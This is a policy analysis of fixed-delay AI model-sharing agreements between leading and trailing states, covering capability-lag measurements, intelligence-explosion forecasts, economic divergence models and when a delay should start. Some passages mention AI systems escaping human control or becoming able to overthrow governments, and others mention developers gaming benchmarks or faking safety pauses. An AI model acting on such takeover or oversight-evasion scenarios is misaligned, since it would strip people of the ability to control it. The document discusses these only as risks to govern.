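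*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes the capabilities that China builds with its own chips, researchers and data from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. The measured lag reflects both, and it would change if American developers slowed down or closed those channels. It is therefore only a rough guide to how far behind China would be without that help, which is the lag that rivals would bargain over.

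### Task length as a second scale

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, is another way to measure these lags. If that length doubles every 131 days, the figure in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about half as long, and one eight months behind can handle tasks a little over a quarter as long. The differences are larger with METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024.

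| Time lag | Gap at 14 ECI points a year | Leader's task length, doubling every 131 days | Leader's task length, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 points | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 7 points | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 8 months | 9.3 points | 3.6 times | 6.7 times |

These multiples assume that a follower's lag on METR's tasks is the same as its lag on other tests, which may not be true.

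The ECI has risen linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially, so a fixed number of ECI points corresponds to a fixed ratio of task lengths. Dividing one rate by the other gives 3.5 to 5 points per doubling of task length. By this rough conversion, if a model trailing by the 8-point gap of early 2026 can manage a one-hour task, the leading model can manage a task of three to five hours.

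It is unclear how long this pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, estimated the new rate at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to June 2026, as Fable 5 landed almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line. By late August the trend line had reached 165, while the best public model was still at 162.5, below the trend but within Epoch's 90% range.

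### Lags in particular skills

A single index can hide large differences between skills, and governments have measured hacking most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capability. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

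AISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The longer lag on long tasks still matters, because sustained independent work is probably what a rival would fear most.

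The testing took place after a large jump at the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains. Kimi K3 did not quite repeat them. CAISI, which tested it jointly with AISI, reported that it reached step 17 on average on the same simulated network, against 28.5 for the best American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI for cyber skills. The narrowing that AISI saw may therefore have stopped, though AISI and Epoch AI used different tests.

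How far behind a model appears can depend heavily on the test, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from the Artificial Analysis index and found that this model had the smallest lag of any leading open-weight release.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag behind the first comparable US model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
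| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | more than 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five domains (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| ECI, by best estimates (Epoch AI) | 8.5 months |

The lag varies even more when other skills are included. K3 ranked first in front-end code, the part of a website that users see, so its lag there was zero or less. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and was far behind the leaders, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

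Even within one skill, the result depends on how much computation the testers allow. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete and found that it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed by the same 5.7 months, so the tasks they could complete were about half as long. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. The extra computation gave the same model a gain equal to ten months of progress at the measured pace.

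### Worn-out tests and unreleased models

Tests become less informative as models improve. If the leader can solve nearly everything on a test, further progress hardly raises its score, and a follower seems to catch up even though it hasn't. METR wrote in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete. Some public benchmarks are also easier to train for than others. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimise harder for the public tests. Its four-month figure may therefore be too low. An agreement that tied handovers to test scores would give both sides further reasons to game them.

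A bigger problem is that outsiders can only test models they can access. Epoch AI warns that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. When the best public models stop improving, as they did on the ECI last summer, outsiders can't tell from public data whether progress has slowed or developers are holding back better models.

Mythos Preview gives some idea of how large a hidden lead could be. Anthropic did not release it to the general public, and it does not appear among the record-holders on the main ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits. jc-aiwiki (2026), a set of notes on that analysis, puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which customers could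 use, was two to three months ahead.

The measured lag depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. No Chinese model had passed o3 by mid-December 2025, so China was eight months behind counting from the release, the date Epoch AI uses in its comparison of the United States and China. Counting from the announcement, China was almost a year behind, although the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

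The true lag equals the public lag plus the time the leader holds a finished model before release, minus the time the follower holds its own. If American developers hold models for four months and Chinese developers for one, a public lag of five months means a true lag of eight. An agreed delay that runs from the end of training would require knowing those holding times, which developers don't routinely publish.

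## What would a one-year delay amount to if AI did most AI research?

If AI systems did most AI research, a one-year delay could easily amount to three years of progress at recent rates, and conceivably ten. The leader would also have the first automated researchers to itself for a year. By the time the recipient got them, the leader might already have passed through the fastest part of the takeoff.

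### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

AI improves as developers use more computing power and find better software, which here includes algorithms, training data and anything else that gets more out of the same chips. A new chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale, but a company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, so most work on automated AI research concentrates on software. Better software lets the same number of chips run more AI researchers, or faster and more capable ones, which then improve the software further, and the process repeats.

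The loop can still weaken, because developers can make each discovery only once and later gains take more work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correctly balancing a model's size with the amount of data it trains on.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reduces this contest to one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling the software also doubles the rate of research effort. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, Forethought's median, the next doubling needs 1.8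 times the effort, but AI supplies effort twice as fast, so the doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.6, the next doubling needs 3.2 times the effort, so it takes longer.

Near that line, any acceleration is gentle, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and share the chips for experiments. In Forethought's model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up the work. At the median values of r and p (0.3 for p), each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. With the same p, it takes 11% less if r is 2.4 and 15% more if r is 0.6.

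Nobody has measured r for automated research. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It raises this to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements made after training. It then cuts the estimate to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines to find new techniques for, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as a field matures. Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and each changes the estimate by more than the 0.2 that separates 1.2 from 1. Forethought's full range is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

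Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, splits the condition in two. AI has to become capable of a growing share of research tasks, and get more research out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. Both are needed because the tasks that still require people would otherwise limit overall progress, or the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

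### What twelve months would span

Besides r, Forethought's model has two main parameters. One is the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. Forethought imagines a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but Forethought expects it to make software progress only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. In one survey Forethought uses, the five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster.

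The other parameter is how far software can improve before no algorithm could get more out of the chips. Forethought guesses that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after full automation. Its reasoning starts from the human brain, which uses roughly 10^24 computing operations in a lifetime of learning. That is ten thousand times fewer than Forethought assumes for training the first automated researcher, and better data and learning rules might make AI training more efficient than the brain's learning. But these gains would be far larger than any on record. The largest that Forethought cites is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years, for the language model GPT-2.

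Forethought drew values from these ranges many times and found about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A "year of progress" means what AI has recently gained in a year from chips and software together. Software has supplied about half of that, so to gain three years of progress in one year from software alone, software would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

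Over the same recent period, effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. That gives a rough conversion for a sharing agreement:

| Progress during a 12-month delay, in years at recent rates | Chance of at least this much | Leader's effective compute relative to the recipient's model | Delay that would keep the ratio at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
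| 1 (recent pace) | – | 10 times | 12 months |
| 3 | about 60% | 1,000 times | 4 months |
| 10 | about 20% | 10 billion times | 5 weeks |

The last column assumes an even pace through the year, but the pace could be very uneven. Forethought also finds about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, and a 10% chance of ten years' progress in the same period. Two states that cut the delay from twelve months to four could still end up with a thousandfold gap.

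The gap can grow this much without a runaway loop. If the initial speed-up is eightfold and r is exactly 1, progress holds steady at four years' worth per calendar year. The size of the initial speed-up therefore matters more to a recipient than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

Effective compute is an abstract unit, so Forethought illustrates it with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A millionfold increase, equal to six years of progress at recent rates, might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A leader that started with 30,000 expert-level systems thinking at 30 times human speed would then have 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. If that happened within the delay, a recipient with as many chips as the leader could run only the original 30,000 systems when the leader had 30 million.

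Three years of progress amounts to 18 points on the ECI at the pace before reasoning models and 42 points at the pace since then. Both are far more than Kimi K3's five-point gap in July 2026.

Forethought calls its estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of its simplifications plausibly make the gap too small. It holds the number of chips constant, for example, but continued growth at the past rate would add another half-year of progress each year. Other simplifications make the gap too large. Forethought assumes that nobody pauses for safety checks, for legal review or to understand what the systems are doing. It also assumes that capability keeps responding to effective compute as it has so far. The main version of the model starts from full automation, but by then weaker systems may already have found many of the easy improvements.

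A variant with gradual automation gives about the same overall result, but the recipient's gap would start widening before anyone could say that AI had taken over the research.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has a faster takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that in March 2027 the leader builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best human programmer faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people would need to reach it with the same chips but no AI help, and how much AI help would shorten that time.

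| Leader's milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

Under a twelve-month delay, the recipient would get its superhuman coder in March 2028, a month before the leader reached superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland typically estimate that humans alone would need 4, 19 and 95 years for the three steps, so the delay would cover roughly a century of unassisted human work on software. Their forecast is very uncertain, with an 80% range for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

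In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their organisation, AI Futures (2025), also replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. In 2026 they began to allow for the time it takes to retrain a model before an improved algorithm is useful, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Even so, in November 2026 Kokotajlo said it was slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

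### What the measurements of 2026 add

Much of the forecasting so far has relied on surveys and intuition, but some direct measurements became available in 2026. The most relevant, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tests research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed the experiments, and a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single advanced chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

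The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% range 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time. Among frontier models, this efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since.

If the newer trend lasted a year, the leader's best AI researcher would be 16 times as efficient with experiments as the one it was sharing. Given the uncertainty in the doubling time, that figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 130. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, ignoring how quickly each model reached them, and found no acceleration. Those scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so a model a year older would score a little over half as high. Presumably the later improvements on each problem are much harder, so a large saving in computing time produces only a slightly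 better result. Which figure matters more depends on whether research is limited by time or by good ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures model. This raised the model's estimated chance that improving research taste alone could drive a runaway takeoff from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. Their test problems have quick feedback and clear scores, which a lot of real research lacks. But Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts, so it might have done better with an equal budget.

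METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that is more directly relevant to handovers because it compares an older model with a newer one. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released about four months apart, and gave each person eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One task can't establish a general rate, but the result suggests that even a four-month delay can leave the recipient's researchers with a noticeably worse tool.

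### The case that chips will hold progress back

Sceptics answer that AI research requires testing ideas as well as having them, and tests need chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, and two versions of its model give opposite answers. In the basic version, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate without more chips. The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives an elasticity of substitution close to zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing unless chips increase in proportion. Forethought's model uses an elasticity of 1, which is between these estimates. Both estimates rest on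 limited data about wages and research computing.

The answer depends mainly on whether progress requires full-scale experiments. *AI 2027*'s forecasters interviewed AI researchers, who thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40%, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. TasteVal also suggests that a model could reduce the number of experiments needed by picking better ones. But all of TasteVal's experiments fitted on one chip, and the results may not carry over to experiments that need thousands. Tadepalli's 49% estimate leaves out the need for full-scale experiments, so it is too high if that need is a serious bottleneck.

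Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a lower estimate. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance over the next three years of a software explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Patel summarizes Erdil's probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 as around 20%, and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

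In an earlier paper, Erdil and a co-author doubted that such an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, the explosion would add at most about a year's worth of progress to a twelve-month gap. The leader would be perhaps a hundredfold ahead in effective compute instead of tenfold, and only for a while. That is still enough to upset an agreement that both sides signed expecting a tenfold gap. Even Erdil's odds are high for a risk that a treaty could cover in advance.

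### Does a lead in months last?

During a takeoff, even a rival with a short unaided lag could fall far behind in capability. Suppose that without any agreement, it would automate its research six months after the leader. At Forethought's median speed-up, the leader makes about two years of progress in those six months and ends up a hundredfold ahead in effective compute. Once the rival speeds up too, it stays six months behind, and the gap stays at about a hundredfold for as long as both keep up that pace. An agreed delay of a year would be useless to this rival, and being six months behind would already be dangerous. This is the argument that a constant lead in time becomes decisive when everyone accelerates. Kokotajlo no longer thinks that holding such a lead would be easy, for reasons given earlier, but the argument holds as long as the lead lasts through the takeoff.

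Theft is the most abrupt way to lose the delay, because a thief would not have to wait for a model to be shared. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, China could steal a superintelligent model in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and the companies could not then slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

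But a stolen copy would also become outdated quickly. If ten years of progress fit into one, a month-old copy would be as far behind as a ten-month-old copy at the old pace. To keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing or have enough chips to continue the research alone. Stolen algorithms would then be more useful than stolen weights, because the thief could keep using them to train better models.

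Fast followers threaten the lead more slowly, and they depend on what the leader sells and publishes. During a takeoff, a company might gain more from using its best model for its own research than from selling it. Followers would then have less to learn from, so the lead could last longer than leads do today.

The RAND Corporation has modelled the same dispute at the level of whole economies. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Once any initial head start has faded and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gap in quality, x, changes at the rate

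λx + βz,

where z is the gap in use. If λ is negative, imitation and leaks close the gap. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. If λ is positive, better AI widens its own lead, as in the research loop. The term βz is what the leader learns by using AI on a large scale.

The blocs can drift apart even if λ is negative. Wider use improves the AI and better AI encourages wider use, and if this feedback is strong enough, it outweighs the forces that would otherwise close both gaps. When hardware is scarce, the blocs can also drift apart because the leader spends its extra income on chips, which let it use more AI and earn more. A handover schedule affects only the quality of the models, so it would not prevent this second feedback.

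Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, whatever the length of the head start, but longer head starts made the divergence more extreme. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46% with a 3-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one, compared with a rise from 39% to 58% when investment adjusted slowly.

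These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma had no data for several of the parameters and drew their values evenly from wide ranges. The range for λ was −0.30 to 0.50, so a self-widening lead was built into more than 60% of the runs. The comparison between head starts is more informative. It suggests that a shorter delay may limit the damage without determining whether the blocs diverge. The effect of a head start in Sytsma's model also fades once the head start ends, whereas a fixed-delay agreement renews the lag with every new AI model.

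In Sytsma's simulations, late correction worked much less well when there was an intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's chips and growth, applied once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of the runs with one. Shortening a delay is a different remedy, but it may also work badly if the parties wait until the gap is obvious.

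### How large a gap confers dominance?

Nobody knows how many points, doublings or factors of ten would give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma's 100-fold income gap is a convenient marker, and Sytsma says that 80 or 120 would do as well, but it does show what economic dominance would mean. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending.

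Reaching that point took about ten years on average in the simulations that had an intelligence explosion and got there, even though the model assumed AI can replace human labour completely. A leader whose AI models were one year ahead would have only begun to turn its lead into wealth when the recipient received the same models.

One reason is that physical construction is slow. Estimates collected by Sytsma put the time to build a chip factory at 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre at 1.25 to 5.5 years. At that speed, the leader could not build a new data centre during a twelve-month delay. New weapons would presumably face similar limits, since people have to manufacture them, test them and learn to use them.

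A software lead may also be temporary. In Forethought's model, the leader eventually slows down as it approaches the limits of software. Under a fixed delay, the recipient would reach the same plateau a year later, and the gap in models would close. The danger is greatest during that year, and it depends on how much the leader can do with better models before its rival catches up. A leader with more chips would keep an advantage after that. By the earlier estimate of computing capacity, the United States could run five times as many copies of the same model as China.

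Slow construction protects the recipient only while construction stays slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* predicts that rapid advances in technology will lead to an "industrial explosion", a sustained acceleration in industrial growth. It models research as a mix of cognitive work and physical inputs, such as laboratories and equipment, and gives cognitive work a weight of about 0.7. On that assumption, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work with no increase in physical inputs would raise total research effort by a factor of about 125, enough to make past construction times a poor guide to future ones. The weight is based on labour's share of today's research spending and may not hold when AI does the work.

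Some uses of a model need no new factories. Hacking is the clearest case, because a developer can use a model to break into computers as soon as training ends, and a year is a long time for others to be exposed to that. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He estimates a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right, the leading developer could gain a decisive advantage, or lose control of its own systems, before the first twelve-month handover was due.

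## What speaks for and against setting the delay in calendar time?

The case for setting the delay in months is mostly practical, because even governments that hardly trust each other can agree on the date. If the leader owes a model on 1 March and hasn't delivered it by the 2nd, everyone can see that it has broken the agreement. A breach of a capability clause is much harder to establish, because somebody has to test both sides' models and both sides have to accept the result. Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro is range from two months to more than eight, depending on the test.

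The testing is also intrusive. To measure the gap, an outsider needs access to the leader's best model, which the leader may not have released and is unlikely to want a rival to examine. With a fixed time lag, the rival doesn't get to examine a model until it is a year old.

A fixed date also removes the incentive the leader would have to make its models look weaker than they are if test scores decided when a model was due. The leader could still send a damaged or weakened copy. As a partial check, the leader could give a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights when training ends, and the recipient could check the file it receives against that fingerprint. This would reveal a swap made after the fingerprint was taken, but not a copy weakened beforehand.

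A known date also helps both sides prepare. The recipient can order chips and train staff in advance, which might remove most of the four months it would otherwise need to get a model running. If the leader sells the model in the meantime, the recipient can see roughly what it will get. The leader knows how long it has to fix weaknesses in its own software before its rival can run the model without restrictions.

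### Who loses when the pace changes

A fixed delay hurts the recipient if progress speeds up and the leader if it slows down. Progress may already be speeding up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). METR later found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. If the whole frontier sped up that much, a twelve-month delay that equalled a gap of 14 ECI points at signing would equal a gap of 28 a year later, and the recipient could not claim a breach.

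The recipient risks more than the leader. The leader can lose at most its lead in models, and it keeps its chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real edge over China is having about nine times the AI computing power, not a few months of research. (The estimates by Abecassis and colleagues imply five times.) The recipient's possible loss has no upper limit. The leader also has more influence over the pace, since it can move chips into research the day after signing.

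Progress can also slow because the leader chooses caution. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

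Under a fixed delay, the leader would lose a month of its lead for every month it paused. A pause is a disadvantage in any race, but here the leader would itself be supplying the models that closed the gap. The obvious fix is not to count safety pauses toward the delay. But the leader could then declare a pause to stop the handovers and secretly continue its research, so the recipient would need some way to check that the pause was real.

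### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, starts using it for its own research on 1 February and puts it on sale on 1 July. A twelve-month delay counted from release is then an eighteen-month delay counted from the end of training. At the recent pace, eighteen months is a gap of 21 ECI points, compared with 14 for twelve months.

Release is the easiest of the three events to see, but also the easiest for the leader to postpone, because the leader can use a model internally for as long as it likes or never sell it at all. A delay counted from release can also fail when the leader acts in good faith. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. If the delay were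 counted from release, it would not have begun for those models.

Starting the clock at first internal use better matches a rival's worry, that the leader will put the model to work. But outsiders can't see that event, and the leader can call early use "testing". Safety rules can also change when it happens. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. If the agreement had counted from full deployment, this precaution would have lengthened the rival's wait, even though it had nothing to do with the rival.

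The end of training seems the best of the three, but it is less definite than it sounds. Developers keep improving a model for months after pretraining, using reinforcement learning and other methods, and save working copies along the way. A leader could use one of those copies for research while claiming the model was unfinished, or count each update as a new model with its own twelve-month delay. The agreement could treat any saved copy as finished once the leader uses it for anything other than training and testing that model. This would close most of the loophole but bring back the argument over what counts as testing.

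Another possibility is to count from the start of pretraining and agree on a longer delay, say eighteen months. The leader could then postpone the sharing date only by postponing the training run, which would also delay its own use of the model. However, a developer can make a lot of progress by training an existing model further, without a new pretraining run from which to count the delay.

All of these dates except public release mark events inside a company, so outsiders can't verify them with a calendar alone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule that only delays internal use requires audited records of how a company uses its chips. Otherwise, the company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

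Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what such records might look like. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the time, the user and any existing model the job runs. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. An auditor with those logs could probably date a model's first use to within days. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That figure applies to shares of computing power, and even a small error there could hide the existence of an undeclared model, which is what a rival most wants to know about.

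### Waiting periods before a model builds its successor

The closest thing to a calendar rule in current AI policy limits how a company may use its own models. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require companies to wait before using each significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

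Such a wait would also limit how far a leader could get during an agreed delay. If every model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, there could be at most four to six AI-built generations in a year, so a recipient on a twelve-month delay would be up to six behind. A 14-day wait would raise the limit to 26, which would hardly constrain anyone, because building a frontier model takes much longer than two weeks.

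First, the estimate leaves out that building time. If each successor takes another two months to build, the 60-to-90-day wait allows only two or three generations a year, and the 14-day wait allows about five.

The estimate also doesn't include how much capability each generation would add. If each added 8 ECI points, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, three generations would add 24 points and six would add 48. The gains from AI-built generations could be larger, or smaller if good ideas become harder to find.

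More importantly, research continues during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day wait by multiplying it by six model generations, which gives 84 extra days before AI escapes human control. Häggström notes that even this figure assumes no progress during the waits. In practice, the company keeps working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this progress by running the AI Futures takeoff model with a wait added. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports similar modelling for an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.

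| Wait before a model may help build the next | Most AI-built generations in a year | Setback to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Setback to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | 6 | about 2 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | 4 | about 2 months | – |

Lifland's single figure for the whole range of 60 to 90 days is a median with a wide spread, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

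So with a wait of two or three months, most of a takeoff would still fit within a twelve-month delay. A much longer wait would help the recipient more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If the leader handed over each model after twelve months, it would then have three months of research with the model before its rival got it. It would have nine or ten months under Amodei's proposal, and eleven and a half under Anthropic's 14-day wait. A rival worried about runaway AI research may care more about that head start than about the age of the model.

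A rule based on age can be unnecessarily rigid. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) allows for a looser version, in which a company could use a newer model as long as it was no more capable than the ones it had trained the required number of months earlier. In a sharing agreement, the same rule would let the leader hand over a newly built model of equal ability and keep the original's design secret. But somebody would have to certify that the two were equal, so the agreement would again depend on a test.

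Even the supposedly pure calendar rules require someone to judge capability before the delay can start, because Amodei's applies to "significantly" better models and Anthropic's to those that advance the frontier. A treaty could avoid that by covering every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, though some handovers would then be pointless.

### Release intervals that lengthen step by step

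Under a proposal on an online forum, developers would agree on a minimum interval between frontier releases and extend it by, for example, two weeks after each one, up to a ceiling of 12 or 24 weeks. A company that now releases a model every six weeks might then wait 8, 10, 12 and 14 weeks, so it would release four models in the first year instead of eight. The gradual approach comes from the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which phased in their limits over years. Nobody gives up much at any one step, release dates are public, and everyone can shorten the intervals again if a competitor breaks the agreement. Chinese developers, already months behind, would lose relatively little by waiting another week or two.

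The rule limits only releases, which is a major weakness. A company could keep improving its models and using them internally, then release a larger improvement at the end of each interval. If the handover clock starts at release, the rule would even make the recipient worse off. A model finished just after the previous release could wait 24 weeks to go on sale and another twelve months for handover, making it about seventeen and a half months old when the recipient gets it.

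The gradual approach might work better in reverse. Two states could start with a twelve-month delay and cut it by a month after each smooth handover, so that neither had to trust the other much at first. But steps fixed in advance would be too slow during a takeoff, when keeping the capability gap constant could require cutting most of the delay within a month.

### Whom a delay holds back

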